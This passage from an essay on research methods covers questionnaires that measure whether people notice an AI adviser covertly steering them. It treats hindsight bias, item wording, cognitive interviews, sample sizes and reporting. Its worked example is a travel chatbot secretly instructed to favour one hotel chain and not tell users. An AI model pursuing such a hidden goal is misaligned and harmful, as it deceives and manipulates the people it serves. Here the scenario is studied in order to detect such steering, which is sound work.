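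When participants explained how the reveal had affected them, people in the warned group more often said that it confirmed a suspicion, while people in the unwarned group more often described it as news. A warned participant who says "I suspected as much" is believable because the interface had warned her. If an unwarned participant says the same thing, the obvious place to look for support is her answer about the assistant's aim.

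### Lock the answer first

Locking an answer means having people submit it before the debrief, with no way to edit it afterward. This is simple, costs nothing and prevents the debrief from affecting the answer. It doesn't recover a passing doubt that a participant had already forgotten, or remove suspicion that the question itself prompted.

An unsteered arm is no substitute for locking, because hindsight can affect both arms in opposite directions. The people who recalled their predictions about Nixon's trips raised the probabilities of what had happened and lowered the probabilities of what hadn't. Participants who learn that their chatbot had a hidden goal may likewise remember more suspicion than they felt, and participants who learn that theirs was honest may remember less. In an invented experiment with 200 people in each arm, the result might look like this:

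| | Reported suspicion before the debrief | Said after the debrief that they had been suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Steered arm | 30% | 50% |
| Unsteered arm | 20% | 10% |
| Gap | 10 points | 40 points |

Once people learn the truth, detection rates rise and false alarm rates fall, so people appear to have been better at spotting bad motives, and less prone to suspect an AI without them, than they were. Most of the wider gap between the two rates comes from the researchers having told them the answer.

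Locked answers also let researchers measure the distortion. Roese and Vohs describe two standard designs. In a memory design, people make a judgement, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their original judgement. In a hypothetical design, one group judges without knowing the outcome, while another group knows it and tries to answer as if it didn't.

In a memory design, Maya would report her suspicion, read the debrief, and then recall what she had reported. But if only two minutes have passed, she may remember which box she ticked, so her answer wouldn't show the distortion that develops over weeks. The hypothetical design avoids this by asking a random part of the sample about their suspicion for the first time after the debrief. Those answers can't be used to calculate the detection rate, so most studies can probably spare no more than a tenth or a fifth of their sample.

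When a later claim contradicts a locked answer, the later claim is sometimes the true one. In the invented experiment, 60 people in the steered arm reported suspicion before they learned the truth and 100 claimed it afterwards, so at least 40 people changed from "no" to "yes". Some of them may have suspected the chatbot but kept quiet out of politeness or fear of losing their payment. Those reasons mostly disappear once the researchers have admitted the deception.

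Confidence ratings also need to be locked before people learn the truth. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who were told they had guessed right were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and found the judgement easy. Similarly, if Maya learns that her hunch about Northbank was correct, she could change her confidence rating from "not sure" to "very sure".

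### Then and now

Another remedy is to ask two questions, such as "During the conversation, did you think the chatbot was trying to achieve something it hadn't told you about?" and "Do you think so now?" A person who has just changed her mind can then report both views, whereas a single question would make her choose between them.

It works best before the debrief, where it can sort people into four groups.

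| During the chat | Now | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suspicion that lasted |
| No | Yes | Suspicion that began when the person looked back, or read the question |
| Yes | No | A doubt that the person dismissed |
| No | No | No suspicion reported at either time |

A single question can easily miss people who had a doubt and dismissed it. The participant who briefly thought that a WhatsApp friend might be an AI, then accepted his explanation, could honestly answer "no" when asked whether the friend was an AI. These people are particularly interesting to anyone studying how an AI keeps its goal hidden, because something made them suspicious and something else reassured them.

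After the debrief, asking people what they suspect now is nearly pointless, since most will repeat what they have just read. Asking what they suspected during the conversation is a problem because they may be unable to set aside what they have since learned. In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they assigned to it by 9.2 points on average, compared with 10.8 points for students without that instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only successful replication on FORRT's list was of this experiment.

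Asking Maya to set aside what she has learned is therefore unlikely to be enough. The two questions make clear which period the researchers mean, which will help if she was confused about that, but they can't restore her access to her earlier state of mind.

Pride may also raise or lower the suspicion people report. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say that they could not have predicted it, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. Maya might insist that the chatbot was impossible to see through, while a customer who rejected Northbank might enjoy having been right and overstate their earlier suspicion. That would strengthen the false link between suspicion and choice that can already arise when people answer after choosing.

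Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently reduces hindsight bias fairly reliably. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, doctors who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis were less biased by learning the correct one, though the bias didn't disappear. Before answering the question about "then", Maya could write down one reason an honest chatbot might have mentioned the fees twice.

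Roese and Vohs recommend asking people for no more than two or three alternatives, because those who struggle to think of alternatives may conclude that there aren't any. Nobody seems to have tried this exercise with suspicion of an AI, and it could talk people out of doubts they really had. It belongs after the locked question, so that it can't affect that answer.

### Replay the transcript

Researchers can also show participants the conversation again and ask them to mark the message where their doubt began, with "I had no doubts" as an option. Rereading the eight messages gives Maya far better cues than trying to remember them. If she marks the second mention of the fees, the researchers learn what made her suspicious, which they couldn't learn from a rating.

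Smith and colleagues used a spoken version of this while designing their interface. After a conversation, each of 12 volunteers said what they thought the assistant had been trying to achieve. A moderator then scrolled back through the transcript with them, stopping at points such as the first warning, warnings the volunteer had ignored, and places where the volunteer's replies had changed. At a message from before the first warning, the moderator asked, "Does this message read differently to you now than it did in the moment?"

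The question is a good one because it presents a change of interpretation as normal, so a participant doesn't have to choose between claiming that she saw through the message and admitting that she missed it. It was also sensible to ask about the assistant's aim before participants opened the transcript, since rereading could have changed their answers. But these volunteers had already seen warnings during the chat, which helped shape the interpretations they described.

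The final interface encourages people to reinterpret the conversation while it is still going on. When the first warning appears, the interface also tags earlier replies that used a manipulation tactic, to show users that the manipulation had already begun in exchanges that felt ordinary. This helps protect people, but it makes their later answers about when they became suspicious hard to interpret, because they could truthfully point to a message that worried them only after it was tagged.

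Even without tags, replay has a weakness. Maya can see the fourth message on the screen, but she reads it knowing what came in the next four. Fischhoff's students also had the full account in front of them, and they judged the same details differently depending on the ending. Her mark may therefore show where the conversation looks suspicious to her now, rather than where she became suspicious. If she makes the mark after the debrief, it almost certainly reflects hindsight at least partly.

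Her messages are a partial check. If she marks the fourth message and her next message was "Do you get paid if I choose Northbank?", the mark is convincing. It is less convincing if her next message was "Great, how do I open an account?", although people can be polite to a chatbot they don't trust.

Researchers could also show the transcript to people who took no part in the conversation and don't know how it ended. Some would stop reading after the second message, some after the fourth and some after the sixth, and all would say whether the chatbot seemed to have an undisclosed goal. If many participants mark the second message, but readers who stop there are no more suspicious than readers of an honest chatbot's second message, the participants probably found that clue by looking back. Outside readers can't be influenced by messages they haven't read, but the comparison is imperfect because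 they have no money to place and may pay less attention, and the question will put some of them on guard.

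## What would a sound questionnaire look like, and how could it be tested?

Suppose researchers want to know whether people notice when an AI travel adviser secretly favours one hotel chain. Each participant plans a trip to Lisbon with the adviser, then picks one of twelve hotels, three from each of four invented chains. In the steered arm, the adviser is instructed to favour one chain without saying so, Larkfield for half of the participants and Ostler for the other half. In the unsteered arm, the same model recommends whichever hotels suit the traveller.

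The questionnaire starts right after participants choose a hotel. Each item has its own page, and participants can't go back. On the first page they read, "There are no right or wrong answers, and nothing you write will affect your payment."

| Item | Answer options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Please describe your conversation with the travel adviser. What, if anything, stood out?" | Text box | People can mention a suspicion before any question has suggested one. |
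| 2. "When the adviser recommended hotels, do you think it was only trying to help you choose, or was it also trying to achieve something it hadn't told you about?" | "Only trying to help me choose"; "Also trying to achieve something it hadn't told me about" (in random order) | With an innocent explanation on offer, neither answer amounts to agreeing with the researchers. |
| 3. "What do you think the adviser was trying to achieve? If you think it had several aims, please list them all." | Text box | Researchers can check the answer against the adviser's real goal. |
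| 4. "You answered [answer to item 2]. How sure are you?" | "Just guessing"; "Fairly sure"; "Very sure" | This separates hunches from convictions, so item 2 doesn't need an "unsure" option. |
| 5. "While you were chatting, did you think the adviser might be trying to achieve something it hadn't told you about?" | "Yes, and I still think so"; "Yes, but I don't think so now"; "No, but I think so now"; "No, and I don't think so now"; "I don't remember" | Only suspicion during the chat could have affected the choice of hotel. |
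| 6a. "Some people in this study had an adviser that favoured one hotel chain. Others had one that didn't. Which do you think you had?" | "One that favoured a chain"; "One that didn't" | People who kept quiet can now report steering without accusing anyone. |
| 6b. "If your adviser did favour a chain, which one would you guess it was?" | The four chains | The answer can be wrong, so it tests what people picked up. |
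| Debrief: "Your adviser had instructions to favour Larkfield hotels and not to tell you. We wanted to find out whether people notice. You can now change your hotel or withdraw your answers." | "Keep my hotel"; "Change my hotel"; "Withdraw my answers" | Participants learn the truth and can undo a choice that the adviser influenced. |
| 7. "Did you notice this during the conversation? If you noticed but didn't say so earlier, why not?" | "Yes, and I said so"; "Yes, but I didn't say so"; "No"; then a list of reasons, such as "I thought it was part of the study" | This helps to explain silence, but doesn't count towards the detection rate. |

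Everyone gets every item, so no one can shorten the questionnaire by giving a particular answer. People in the unsteered arm read in the debrief that their adviser had no instructions to steer them, and in item 7 they report whether they had suspected any.

Item 5 uses the word "might" so that someone who sees a 30% chance of a hidden goal can report that doubt, even though they will probably choose "only trying to help" in item 2.

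Item 6a has a precedent in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, an experiment in which people identified perpetrators' faces and later saw other faces presented as their choices. Afterwards, the researchers told them that some participants had seen switched faces and others hadn't, and asked which group they thought they were in. This statement was false because the experiment had no group without switches, but the equivalent statement would be true in the hotel study.

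### Three travellers

Ruth, Tom and Ines all talked to an adviser that favoured Larkfield. Ruth asked for somewhere near the station, got a Larkfield two miles away, and decided the adviser was on commission. Tom noticed nothing, but reading item 2 makes him think researchers wouldn't ask without a reason. Ines noticed the same thing as Ruth, but assumes it is part of the study and doesn't want to cause trouble.

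| Item | Ruth | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | "Useful, but it kept going back to Larkfield" | "Quick and friendly" | "Very helpful" |
| 2. Motive | Also something else | Also something else | Only helping |
| 3. Aim | "Selling me a Larkfield room" | "Collecting my data?" | "Finding me a hotel" |
| 4. How sure | Very sure | Just guessing | Fairly sure |
| 5. Then and now | Yes, and still | No, but now | No, and not now |
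| 6a. Which adviser | Favoured a chain | Favoured a chain | Favoured a chain |
| 6b. Which chain | Larkfield | Ostler | Larkfield |
| 7. Noticed | Yes, and said so | No | Yes, but didn't say so |

Item 2 alone gives the correct count of people who noticed the steering, two of the three, but misidentifies them. Ruth and Ines noticed it, while Ruth and Tom report a hidden goal. Items 3 to 5 distinguish Tom from Ruth. Until item 6, Ines's answers look like those of someone who noticed nothing.

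People like Ines may be common. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs. Eight times, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. They mentioned only 56% of the switches. But after learning about the trick, they picked out 84% of the switched pairs from a sheet of all the pairs, and they rarely picked a pair that hadn't been switched. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a switch, nine said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment.

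The share of people who notice but say nothing could be quite different for an AI adviser, because a hidden motive has to be inferred, while a switched photograph can be seen. The method is still worth copying, because correctly picking out the switched pairs is better evidence of noticing than a "yes" to "Did you notice?". People who hadn't noticed would mostly have picked the wrong pairs. Item 6b works in the same way, so it has to come before the debrief names the chain.

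People like Tom may be rarer than people like Ines. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* describes two experiments in which researchers admitted to some participants that they had used deception, then asked them about suspicion. The admission didn't increase reported suspicion. This suggests that questions that merely hint at deception won't increase it either, but questions about an AI's motives might still do so. The unsteered arm will show how many people answer as Tom did.

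### Where the three still look alike

The questionnaire can misclassify all three. If Tom had guessed "earning commission from a hotel" and was too embarrassed to admit he had only just thought of it, his answers to items 2, 3 and 5 would look much like Ruth's. Only item 1 would clearly distinguish her from him, and many people write very little in a text box. In *Moral echoes* (2026), a study of how people respond to music, only 26 participants made a genuine attempt to answer an open question about the experiment's true purpose. The rest left it blank or wrote something like "N/A". Item 1 should get fuller answers, because describing a conversation is easier than guessing a study's purpose.

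Ines is even harder to classify. Someone who noticed nothing would still have a one in four chance of picking Larkfield in item 6b, and her claim in item 7 could be hindsight. If she had asked the adviser in her messages, "Is there anything that isn't a Larkfield?", the researchers would have good reason to believe her.

Item 6b is more useful for the group as a whole. Suppose 140 people in the steered arm show no suspicion in items 1 to 5. If none of them had noticed anything, about 35 would choose the favoured chain by chance. If 56 do (40%), the correction for lucky guesses gives (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 20%, so about 28 of the 140 had some idea which chain it was, though not necessarily any suspicion. The researchers should check the 25% chance rate against the guesses in the unsteered arm.

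### Listening to people answer

Before using the questionnaire, researchers should find out whether people understand it as intended. The usual method is a cognitive interview, in which a volunteer answers the draft questions and explains how they reached each answer. *Cognitive Interviewing* (Willis, 1999) describes two techniques. In a think-aloud interview, volunteers say whatever goes through their minds, and the interviewer says little beyond "tell me what you're thinking". In verbal probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions.

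Thinking aloud can expose ambiguities that the researchers never considered. In Willis's example, a person asked how many times they had talked to a doctor in the past year wonders whether to count a neighbour who is a doctor, their children's paediatrician and a chiropractor. A volunteer answering item 2 might say, "Well, all these companies want your data, so yes." If several people said that, the item would be measuring opinions about the industry, and the researchers would need to tie it more closely to the hotel recommendations.

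Most people need practice at thinking aloud. Willis suggests having them count the windows in their home while describing what they picture. Even after practice, some just answer the questions without saying what they are thinking. Thinking aloud may make others think harder than they normally would, which is a particular problem for a suspicion questionnaire because extra thought can produce suspicion.

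Probes are even riskier, because if the interviewer stops after item 2 to ask what "something it hadn't told you about" means, the answers to items 3 to 5 will no longer be typical. Interviewers can instead ask their probes after the volunteer has finished the questionnaire, which Willis recommends for questionnaires that people fill in by themselves, but by then people may have forgotten what they were thinking and make up an explanation. A reasonable compromise is to have volunteers think aloud during the questionnaire and save the probes for afterwards.

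*What do you think it means?*, a guide to cognitive interviewing for research on health services, arranges sample probes by the four steps of answering a question. For the hotel questionnaire, they might be:

| Step | Probe | Problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "How would you ask item 2 in your own words?" | The person thinks it is about data collection |
| Recall | "Which part of the conversation were you thinking of?" | The person is thinking of chatbots in general |
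| Judgement | "How did you decide between the two answers?" | The person reasoned that the study must involve a trick |
| Answering | "Was there an answer you wanted that wasn't there?" | The person suspected the hotel company but not the adviser |

Probes can also lead people toward an answer. Willis advises interviewers to name all the reasonable possibilities instead of suggesting one, so "Were you thinking of this adviser, of chatbots in general, or of something else?" is better than "Were you thinking of chatbots in general?"

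The volunteers need to have had a real conversation with the adviser, and they should come from both the steered and unsteered arms. Willis recommends testing a screening question for foot problems on people with healthy feet too, in case they also say "yes". Interviews with people from the unsteered arm could likewise reveal why people accuse an honest adviser.

### How many interviews?

Willis writes that a round of cognitive interviews seldom needs more than 12 to 15 interviews, that four may be enough for an early draft, and that researchers usually manage up to three or four rounds. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, found that small samples miss many problems. They deliberately damaged 60 survey questions and ran 90 interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. They then drew random sets of these interviews to see how many problems smaller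 studies would have found. On average, five interviews found 47 problems, 20 found about half, and 50 found 80%. Small sets were better at finding serious problems than minor ones, but even large sets missed some serious ones.

Blair and Conrad also give a formula for the chance of finding a particular problem at least once. Let *p* be the share of people who have the problem, *d* the chance that the interview reveals it when it occurs, and *n* the number of interviews:

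chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

Suppose one person in ten misreads item 2, and an interview with such a person reveals the misreading 70% of the time. Ten interviews would then have a 52% chance of finding the problem, and 30 would have an 89% chance, so three rounds of ten, with revisions in between, would be sensible. However, only the last ten interviews could reveal a problem introduced by the final revision. The University of Michigan's guidance, also called *Cognitive Interviewing*, says that changes to a questionnaire may require another round. It mentions online probing as an alternative. Researchers could add a text box with a probe to the end of an online pilot and collect hundreds of short explanations cheaply.

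Researchers need an experiment to find out how common a problem is, because interviews can't show this. Willis warns against assuming that a problem found in 25% of interviews will affect 25% of respondents, since interview volunteers aren't a representative sample.

### How many people does a wording test need?

Suppose the researchers run a split-ballot experiment in which half the participants get item 2 and half get "Did you notice any bias in the adviser's recommendations?" They expect 22% of the steered arm to answer "yes" to the bias question, about what Salvi and colleagues found with a similar question. They want to be able to tell whether asking item 2 instead raises that to 32%.

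They need to choose two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that if the wordings were equivalent, they would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Having 80% power means that if the 10-point difference is real, they will detect it 80% of the time. On a bell curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two expected rates, the number of people needed for each version is:

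n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

That gives 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.2176) / 0.01, or about 305 people per version. With 100 per version, the researchers would miss the difference nearly two-thirds of the time. To detect a rise from 22% to 27% instead, they would need about 1,160 per version.

But item 2 might also get more false alarms. These two outcomes would look identical to researchers who tested only the steered arm:

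| | Bias question | Item 2, first outcome | Item 2, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered arm | 22% | 32% | 32% |
| Unsteered arm | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Only in the first outcome is item 2 the better question.

Telling these apart means testing whether the effect of the wording differs between the arms. There are now four groups, each of which adds some random error:

n = 7.85 × (0.1716 + 0.2176 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 0.10²

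That comes to about 450 people in each group, or 1,800 altogether, almost three times as many as in the simpler test. After the conversation, the researchers should randomly assign each person one version of the wording, randomizing separately within each arm. The wording of item 2 is likely to affect later answers, so answers to items 3 to 5 can be compared fairly only among people who saw the same version.

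### Testing it on people who know

A split-ballot experiment compares wordings, but it doesn't show how often the questionnaire identifies people who noticed a hidden goal. Psychologists have the same problem with suspicion probes, which are questions about whether participants saw through an experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, researchers have used these probes for decades without systematically validating them.

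To estimate how many people notice a hidden goal but don't report it, the study could add a group who definitely know about it. For an extra 150 people, the adviser could appear to malfunction halfway through the chat and display a line of its instructions: "Recommend Larkfield where possible. Do not mention this." Suppose 105 of them (70%) later report a hidden goal in item 2. The false-alarm correction can then use 70% instead of 100% as the reporting rate among people who notice. If 22% report a hidden goal in the steered arm and 10% in the unsteered arm, the estimated share who noticed rises from 13% to (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 20%.

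The 70% is only a rough guide. Some people will skim past the leaked line, and those who read it may be more willing to report the goal than people who infer it from a few odd recommendations, because their evidence is much stronger. Running the test is still better than assuming that everyone who notices the goal will report it.

### What to report

Readers often can't tell how researchers measured suspicion. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* (2023), by Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, examined 1,130 studies published in a leading social psychology journal between 2000 and 2022. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article on the paper, 75% of the studies used some form of deception, but only 12% reported using a suspicion probe to assess its effects. Of those, 77% gave the results and 30% discussed scoring, often only to say that someone had scored the answers. Barrett and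 colleagues suggest that journals require researchers to describe the probe, how they scored it, and why they kept or excluded particular answers.

*Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression* (2026) needs only one paragraph to list its four interview questions in order, starting with "What do you think this study was about?", and give its three-point scale from "not suspicious" to "highly suspicious". Four raters scored each transcript, the majority decided, and a fifth rater broke ties. The researchers had committed in advance to excluding highly suspicious people.

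A detection rate for a hidden goal needs somewhat more. Readers should be able to find:

- the exact wording, answer options and order of the items, and what participants already knew about the study
- when people answered, relative to the conversation, their choice and the debrief, and whether they could change earlier answers
- what counts as detection, including any cut-off or coding rules, and whether the researchers fixed these in advance
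- the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from the same item, with the number of people behind each and a margin of error
- how the AI in the unsteered arm behaved, especially whether it also made recommendations
- how many people named the right goal, and how many would have done so by guessing
- who coded the open answers, how well they agreed, and whether they knew which arm each answer came from
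- how many people skipped an item, left early or were paid extra for a correct answer
- how many people the researchers excluded from each arm, why, and what the results look like with them included

The main result can still be reported briefly, for example: "Of 450 people in the steered arm, 144 (32%) said that the adviser was also trying to achieve something it hadn't told them about, compared with 45 of 450 (10%) in the unsteered arm. Of the 144, 101 named the right chain."

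Excluding participants for being suspicious needs particular care. The research psychologist David Chester argues in the Association for Psychological Science's article that nobody should exclude participants based on an unvalidated probe. He adds that people from groups that scientists have exploited have good reason to be suspicious, so excluding suspicious people may disproportionately exclude them. In a hidden-goal experiment, steering makes people suspicious, so dropping suspicious participants would remove more people from the steered arm than from the unsteered one, and the arms would no longer be comparable. It would also leave the people whom the AI fooled most thoroughly. In *Moral echoes*, excluding people who had guessed the study's purpose removed 4, 9, 2 and 1 participants from the four groups, although the results barely changed.

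Researchers should also describe their cognitive interviews in full. *The Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)* (Boeije and Willis, 2013) proposes a common format for this because published reports often don't make clear what the interviewers did.

### When one item is enough

The full questionnaire might take three or four minutes. Paying 1,800 people £9 an hour for three and a half minutes would cost about £945. Coding is the larger burden, because items 1 and 3 would produce 3,600 written answers, and two coders spending 20 seconds each on every answer would need 40 hours in total. A longer questionnaire would also tire participants, who would then write less, and every extra question about motives would give them another hint.

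Many studies therefore use a single item. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), shoppers who had used an AI assistant rated their agreement with "I was concerned that the assistant may manipulate me using sponsored recommendations." Their ratings could show whether one assistant worries people more than another, but not how many people noticed a particular assistant steering them. Someone could worry about manipulation without seeing any sign of it, or could get the idea from the item itself, since it names the goal.

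One item is enough when suspicion is a side issue, or when researchers want to use the same question to compare several versions of an AI or track one over time. Item 2 would be a good choice if people in an unsteered arm answer it too. One item isn't enough to support a claim that an AI steered people without their noticing, because Ines would count as evidence for that claim and Tom as evidence against it.

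Researchers can also combine the two approaches by giving everyone item 2 and a random quarter of participants the full questionnaire. Answers to the full questionnaire would show what a "yes" to item 2 usually means, including how many people name the right goal and how many had thought of it only when asked. Comparing the two groups' answers to item 2 would show whether describing the conversation first changes how people answer it.
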